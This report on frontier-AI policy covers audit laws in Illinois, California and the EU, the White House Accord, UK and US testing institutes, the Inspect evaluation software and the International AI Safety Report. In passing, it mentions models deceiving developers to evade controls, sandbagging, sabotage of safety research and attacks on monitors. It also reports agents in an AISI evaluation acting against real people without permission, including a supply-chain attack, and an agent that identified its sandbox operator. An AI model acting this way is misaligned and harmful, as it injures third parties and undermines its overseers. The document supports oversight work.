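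The Illinois text, which closely follows California's, defines an incident narrowly. Most kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face without causing any reported deaths or injuries, so a similar attack might not have to be reported unless the models also deceived their developer.

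### "Trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, an expert study commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, first set out this "trust but verify" approach in 2025. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they have most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

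So far the "trust" half is much better developed. California can learn of a problem from an incident report or a whistleblower, and can penalise a false statement once it knows the statement is false. But nobody has the job of routinely comparing a company's framework with what its staff do. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

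Some contributors to the report have joined organisations with an interest in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author who also co-led the 2025 study, now works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Another co-author has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves came after the work and don't undermine the report's reasoning.

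### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, auditors the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods, funding and governance.

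SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations, but it may have an effect through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier draft, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). That would have given companies a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

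The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines internal controls necessary for compliance with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This requirement is narrower than the general ban on unregistered AI audits described by Transparency Coalition, which supports the law. A non-profit that tests a model's hacking ability out of scientific interest probably wouldn't need to register.

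Registered auditors must tell the client what they couldn't examine and keep their evidence for ten years. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. That rule would have prohibited the job talks between Anthropic and one of METR's evaluators if that assessment had counted as a covered audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that restriction.

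The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet most of the requirements by following their profession's existing standards. This could bring in large firms quickly, though auditing company accounts doesn't prepare them to tell whether a model was sandbagging.

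Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The study covers existing standards, other states' practices and the likely cost. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) allots it $25,000, less than a tenth of the estimated price of the cheapest frontier audit. HB 797 imposes no duties on developers or auditors. Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

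### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American state laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

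The expectation of outside evaluation comes from the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of its risk assessment, which starts before release. This ties the work to new models instead of a yearly schedule. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable.
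- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies less reason to find one. A company could offer unattractive terms, get no suitable applicants and go ahead without an evaluator. The code also calls for signatories to give outside evaluators free access to models after release. Signatories send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

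Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can therefore order an outside evaluation even if the developer has avoided one under the code.

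The penalties are also much heavier than in the United States. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

### The White House Accord

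On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
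2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer is useful because it gives an auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work is being audited. But the accord doesn't say how often audits must happen, doesn't require companies to publish anything, and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the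 possibility of later laws.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after its AI task force met with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, Stan reports.

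On this schedule, an auditor who starts work in early January would begin a month before the company's standards are ready, and may have to use unfinished standards to judge controls that the company is still designing. Starting early could be an advantage if the auditor can criticise the draft standards, but the auditor would then be checking a system it had helped to design. A separate federal framework, under which companies give the government access to models before release, is also voluntary.

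In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a stronger proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly committee's summary, large developers would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The auditors would assess whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. If a law like this passed, Illinois could let developers comply with it instead of the state's own rules. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because Illinois can accept only federal rules that require equivalent audits.

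### Binding and voluntary duties compared

| Instrument | Force | Who is covered | Outside check | What becomes public | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Yearly audit of compliance | Summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Same thresholds | None required | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million |
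| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Same thresholds | None required | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary, with criteria due by 2028 | Auditors who seek designation | None required | Criteria for designation | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | None required | Registry entries | Removal from the registry |
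| EU AI Act | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Models with systemic risk | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts | No audit report | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories | Evaluation of new models, with two exceptions | Summaries, where needed | The Commission can still enforce the Act |
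| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Audit of safety controls, with no set frequency | Nothing required | No penalty |

### The case for making audits compulsory

A voluntary system doesn't cover companies that refuse to take part, and those may be the companies that most need scrutiny. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, did not sign the White House Accord. A company that agrees to take part can also withdraw, as Anthropic did when it stopped METR's check of its computing budget midway. A legal duty would prevent this and would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage to rivals that skip audits.

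Anthropic's position has changed. In 2024 it expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought it was too early to know which standards would work. In a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quotes, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. No American law signed so far is nearly as strict.

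Transparency Coalition points to financial auditing, where firms stake their reputations on a client's accounts. The Enron case weakens this comparison as support for compulsory audits, because Enron's audits were compulsory and the fear of ruin didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving the company's accounts.

### The case against

The most common objection is that there is no agreed way to do these audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, citing a lack of audit standards, professional rules and resources. The Assembly committee thought this helped explain why California had repeatedly failed to enact an audit requirement. Legislators had removed audit requirements from bills on frontier models, companion chatbots and health care.

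Waiting for standards before requiring audits also has a drawback, because auditors develop standards largely by doing audits, and few firms will train staff for work that nobody has to buy. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a sensible compromise, which MultiState notes gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. But Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since accountants may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

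The Chamber also opposed a seven-member state commission that an earlier version of SB 813 would have created to write standards, arguing that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which can bring in thousands of experts but take years to agree on a standard. Legislators dropped the commission from the bill.

The direct cost is a weak objection for companies this large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. A more serious objection is that the few organisations that can test frontier models will have less time to look for dangerous abilities if they spend it checking paperwork in Illinois.

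Costs would also rise if many states required different audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. So far the differences are modest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three frontier laws share a core template. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable.

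The objection that audits become box-ticking applies most directly to Illinois. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much easier to keep, and easier for an auditor to confirm, than a promise to run a particular study before every release. Publication limits this somewhat, because outsiders can compare frameworks and the company must publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

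Anthropic's policy proposal from June would require a developer to give an independent evaluator its unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review of the report's substance, covering the quality of the evidence, whether the redactions were justified and any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Such a review could go ahead before standards are agreed because, unlike a certificate, it doesn't need a pass mark. The reviews would work much like METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, except that a company could no longer decline to have one.

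## Government testing institutes and the software they share

Governments also test frontier models themselves, mostly without a legal right to access them before release. The British and American institutes depend on agreements with developers. Britain's institute also releases much of its testing software for free, and other evaluators have built on it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In June 2023 the British ministry responsible for AI employed one AI researcher. Less than a year later its new institute, AISI, had over 30 technical staff and had tested a frontier model before release, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). AISI now has £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

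AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". British law doesn't oblige developers to hand over unreleased models or act on AISI's findings, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements. One such agreement, made with Microsoft in May 2026, covers high-risk abilities, safeguards and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

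AISI's tests cover hacking, chemical and biological dangers, and the strength of safeguards. AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and one of its teams attacks the monitors that companies run internally. The public sees only what AISI publishes and what developers put in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. This is some evidence that AISI is the more productive tester, but developers choose what goes into a card, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

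AISI also has close ties to the rest of the British government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. AISI can't give companies orders, but these ties mean its warnings can reach ministers quickly.

### The American center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI followed in May 2026.

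NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

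CAISI has much less money than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for this year because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. Neither figure includes what the intelligence agencies spend on their own tests.

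The center has also had an unstable year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes his replacement, Chris Fall, on the value of independent measurement. Fall resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. By November the center had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still presents it as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

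Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, since the center could gain influence within the government while losing the freedom to share its findings with the public.

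### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, a leading role in testing models for hacking ability. The order, printed as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention CAISI. It only requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. It sets up the following process:

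1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
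4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

Only hacking ability counts toward the threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but gave novices real help with a biological weapon would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the arrangement could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days isn't long enough. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

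The White House said on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document or say how it would measure models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In late August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The text was still secret five weeks after the White House announcement, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

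Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who receives the results or what happens after a bad result.

CAISI is also making less of its work public. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In his letter, Budd noted that CAISI had published findings of serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that this helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

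### Stopping a release

CAISI has no power to stop a release, and the executive order doesn't create one. But on June 12 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department did this with export controls, which normally restrict what a company may sell abroad.

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the test results affected the decision. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic was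 able to restore its models on July 1.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the later framework "voluntary" in name only. The criticism is fair, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its best products has a strong reason to volunteer. Under an ordinary licensing system, the developer would at least know which test its model had to pass. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected that the government had acted through "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

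A House committee advanced a bill on June 25 that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The bill would make it harder for a president to dismantle the center, but officials could still ignore its findings.

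### The EU, Japan, Singapore and Australia

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal basis for its access, so a developer can't end its scrutiny by leaving an agreement. The AI Office still needs people who can run difficult tests, whether its own staff or experts it appoints.

The other institutes, in Japan, Singapore and Australia, advise and do research but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Japan founded its institute in February 2024 within a public information technology agency, and it has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming. Singapore named a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute in May 2024. Australia announced an institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding.

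| Body | What its access rests on | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | None |
| US CAISI, now CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | None of its own. The Commerce Department has used export controls |
| US NSA | Voluntary framework, up to 30 days | None under the executive order |
| EU AI Office | EU law | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
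| Institutes of Japan, Singapore and Australia | Cooperation with developers and other institutes, and public models | None |

Institutes can make up for some of these differences by working together, but their agreements vary. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. AISI describes its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute more modestly, as collaboration on good practice and shared research findings. It published a joint statement with Germany a month later. Germany has also established an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

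AISI hoped from the start that a network of institutes would make it simpler for companies to deal with many governments. A developer that won't give an unreleased model to ten institutes might give it to one or two and let them share their conclusions, but the other governments would then have to trust tests they hadn't run.

### Testing the same models in ten languages

A developer may test its safeguards mostly in English and miss a weakness that appears when someone makes the same request in Telugu. Members of the international network of institutes looked for such weaknesses in a joint exercise in early 2025. Singapore's institute led the work, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain also took part.

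The teams tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they didn't need a developer's permission. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Japanese, Farsi, Malay and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A model and human reviewers then judged the responses.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the model that marked the answers both varied with the language and the type of harm. The teams concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local culture and that reviewers need clearer instructions.

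These findings can't support a precise ranking of languages by safety, though the exercise is better evidence about how to run multilingual tests. If the teams had spread 6,000 prompts evenly, each combination of language and harm would have had 120. A failure rate of 10% would then have a margin of error of more than five percentage points on each side. Different people also reviewed different languages, so an apparent weakness in one language could come partly from stricter reviewers.

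In July 2025, AISI reported on another exercise by the network, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and it too was meant mainly to improve testing methods.

Britain and the United States jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI published this result on its website after the reported pause on CAISI's publications, so the public could still learn of some of the American center's work.

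### How Inspect became public

Institutes can compare results more easily if they run their tests with the same software. AISI built Inspect, its program for running and scoring tests, for its own staff. In an announcement dated April 21, 2024 on its website, AISI said it was making the code open source, and ministers formally launched the software on May 10. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) said the release would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world".

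AISI's progress report from that month gives coordination as a reason for opening the code. Governments, companies and universities can all download the same program, which is easier than agreeing on tests in advance. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) adds that outsiders are more likely to trust a government's methods if they can inspect them. J.J. Allaire created Inspect at AISI and later founded Meridian Labs, which now develops it with the institute, so the case study partly promotes his own work. But the argument about trust is sound, and outsiders have used the open code to find and fix faults.

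The software's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even commercially. Evaluators can start with an existing test, then write their own in Python or connect a new kind of sandbox. They can also submit improvements to the maintainers, who may add them to the main code. More than 240 people had contributed to that code by June 2026. Others build separate additions, such as the ready-made tests in Inspect Evals and Anthropic's scenario generator, Petri.

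### Who uses it, and for what

Apollo Research is the best-documented adopter of Inspect. After trying it for three months, Apollo retired its own evaluation software and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", in particular secure sandboxes for agents and tools for examining a model's internals.

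The time saved matters to a small organisation. Suppose, hypothetically, that two engineers would have needed six months to build those features. A group of 15 to 20 people would then save one person-year, or 5% to 7% of its annual work.

Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect to run larger tests, and it contributes code to Inspect itself.

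| Adopter | Use | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | All new evaluations | AISI, quoting Apollo |
| METR | The base of its cloud testing platform | A METR employee, quoted by AISI |
| Anthropic | The base of Petri | Anthropic's published tool |
| US government testers | Parts of the software | Reports on the American testers' work |
| Other government institutions | Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit | AISI, without naming them |

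The last row is the weakest evidence. AISI has an interest in showing that its software is popular, and because the institutions aren't named, nobody can ask them whether they use it for important decisions or only tried it once. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) suggested that open tools like Inspect might help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but that prediction doesn't establish that the AI Office uses Inspect.

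### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect alone isn't enough to test a frontier model safely. An institute also needs somewhere to run the agent's commands, a way to pay for and record its use of the model, and computers powerful enough to run open-weight models. Most teams have had to work this out for themselves. In June 2026, AISI published an Engineering Playbook that describes its own setup and links to the code it has released. The Playbook divides the work into five layers.

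The first, Evaluate, is Inspect itself. Isolate covers the sandboxes, with stronger barriers for riskier work.

The Connect layer sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It records who used which model and controls the cost. Such controls might have limited the theft of METR's model credits in March.

Run gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power. Scale lets an institute host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. An institute with its own copy of a model can examine the internals and repeat a test years later, whereas a company may withdraw a model it hosts.

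Organisations can adopt all or part of the system. A university might use only Inspect and a simple sandbox, while a government setting up an institute could copy all five layers. AISI calls the Playbook a snapshot of its current methods and says it will keep updating the document.

A later incident at AISI showed why the Isolate layer needs updating. During a routine hacking evaluation, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. AISI disclosed the incident, and on October 1 it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Organisations that copied AISI's design in June may need the same changes.

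AISI has also released smaller tools. One, optstop, runs a test only until the estimate is precise enough. Another, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did in a long test and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Other governments' tools

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, set up by a government agency, released Project Moonshot in 2024. Moonshot combines benchmarks with red-teaming and has a web interface, so it is convenient for a company checking a customer service chatbot before launch. Inspect takes more work to use but is better suited to testing an agent that runs commands for hours.

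Japan's institute released its own open-source tool, aisev, in 2025. It is organised around the institute's guide to evaluating AI safety, so a Japanese company can use it to follow official advice. A British or American evaluator would have less reason to choose it, because the guide was written mainly for developers and providers in Japan.

NIST's Dioptra software, released in 2024, measures how much attacks such as tampering with the training data damage a machine learning model's performance. This is useful for a model that sorts images, but it wouldn't measure whether a chatbot can plan a break-in.

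*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's programme for testing models on unseen data. The programme is more closed, and other institutes can't repeat its tests without NIST's help.

These tools are complementary, and an institute could use several of them. But their scores are hard to compare, even on the same questions, because the tools may word prompts differently, allow a different number of attempts or grade answers by different rules.

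### Comparable results and shared mistakes

Shared software removes some of the differences between institutes' tests. If Australia's institute and AISI run the same version of a test with the same settings, a gap between two models' scores is less likely to come from the software. Sharing also saves the institutes money, because when one team fixes a sandbox or scorer, the others get the fix by updating.

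Institutes that share software can also share its mistakes, such as the blank-target fault in two of Inspect's scorers. Two institutes using those scorers could have reached the same wrong result, and a reader might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Institutes that share a testing program also share its faults. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that makes a dangerous model look safe. If two institutes write separate programs with independent faults, the chance that both miss the danger is 1%, compared with 10% if they share one program. A shared program's many users may find faults that a single team would miss. If this cut the chance to 3%, sharing would still be riskier than using two separate programs but safer than one institute working alone.

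Few institutes can afford to write their own software, so most must realistically choose between shared software and very little testing. Repeating the most important tests on a second program would still be sensible. Apollo's old software could have been used for this, but Apollo retired it when it switched.

Widely used software may also be easier for a model to recognise. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent inside a sandbox on its research platform identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of its research history, even though AISI had taken some precautions. Published code and documentation could give future models more clues to such details.

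AISI and Meridian Labs control the main version of Inspect, and a British government could cut AISI's budget. The licence reduces the risk of depending on these maintainers, because it would let others carry on with the existing code. They would need engineers who understand it, though, and METR and Apollo would have to find the time alongside their own evaluations.

Institutes can share software without sharing their tests. AISI keeps many of its hacking tasks private, and the NSA's benchmark is classified. Another institute can copy the program and still be unable to reproduce the most important results. Institutes could exchange private tests under agreements like the one between Britain and the United States, but each exchange increases the risk that the questions leak. It would be safer for a partner to send its model, or the address of a model, to the institute that holds the test and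 receive the scores.

A shortage of engineers may limit smaller institutes more than any of this. They need staff to install the five layers, keep agents from escaping, read the transcripts and decide whether a software update has changed a score.

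## How evidence on risk is synthesised for policymakers

A testing institute can tell a minister how certain models performed on its own tests. To decide on a law, the minister also needs to know what other evaluators found, where evaluators disagree, and how well these findings predict harm outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main attempt to answer these questions for many governments at once. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition, which has 220 pages and 1,451 references, in February 2026.

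### Who writes the report

According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report. The British government commissioned the report, and AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

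The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He leads the writing team, oversees the report from beginning to end and is ultimately responsible for it. More than 100 experts contribute. About 30 of them write, and most of the others advise or review.

For the 2026 International AI Safety Report, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, but the writers kept full discretion over the content (Bengio and colleagues). A government can therefore object to a sentence through its nominee but can't remove it. The government also isn't committed to what the report says just because its nominee read the draft.

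Review takes place in stages:

1. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects.
2. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society read a combined draft.
3. The writers and the chair consider the comments and decide which to adopt.

The industry reviewers of the 2026 report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct errors about their own systems that outsiders might miss, but they also have an interest in how the report describes those systems.

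### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues say they want to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California's "trust but verify" law is one response to the dilemma.

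Thresholds for training compute show how an early rule can go wrong. Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the thresholds don't count this extra computing. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still gain the abilities that worried legislators.

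The dilemma is worst for the risks that scientists understand least, so the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks". These are risks from the most capable systems, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons development and loss of control.

The evidence is slow to become conclusive partly because pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem known as the "evaluation gap". Some of the gap arises because tests don't measure what they are meant to measure (poor construct validity). The rest arises because real users and settings are too varied for any test to cover.

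A system can look better than it is. In one study that the report cites, experienced programmers believed AI was making them more productive when it had slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. In another, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. But tests can also understate danger. Outsiders have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests found, by running them with better supporting software. Policymakers therefore can't treat a low score on a test for dangerous abilities as reassurance, or a high score as proof of danger.

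### Wording doubt and disagreement

The contributors stated in the first edition that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in Knott's lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*. The writers deal with this mainly by separating what the evidence establishes from what it leaves open. In the 2026 edition, they call the evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks "strong", but say it is uncertain whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe, because an increase in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

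A table in the cyber chapter grades AI's contribution to several recent trends. AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because these tasks are clearly within its abilities and several sources report criminals using it for them. Its contribution to data theft "appears to be limited". The stated reasons make these grades easier to check, but the table doesn't attach probabilities to the words, so two readers may understand "very likely" differently.

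Reports for policymakers usually set out both positions where experts disagree. For example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others expect lower employment and wages. Presenting both positions is fair to each side, but a minister can't learn from it whether economists are evenly split or a handful disagree with the rest.

Findings can also lose important details when writers shorten them. The cyber chapter describes a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had put into real software. In the executive summary, this becomes 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". A reader of the summary could conclude that the system found most of the flaws that programmers leave by accident. Nobody could have measured that, because nobody has a complete list of those flaws.

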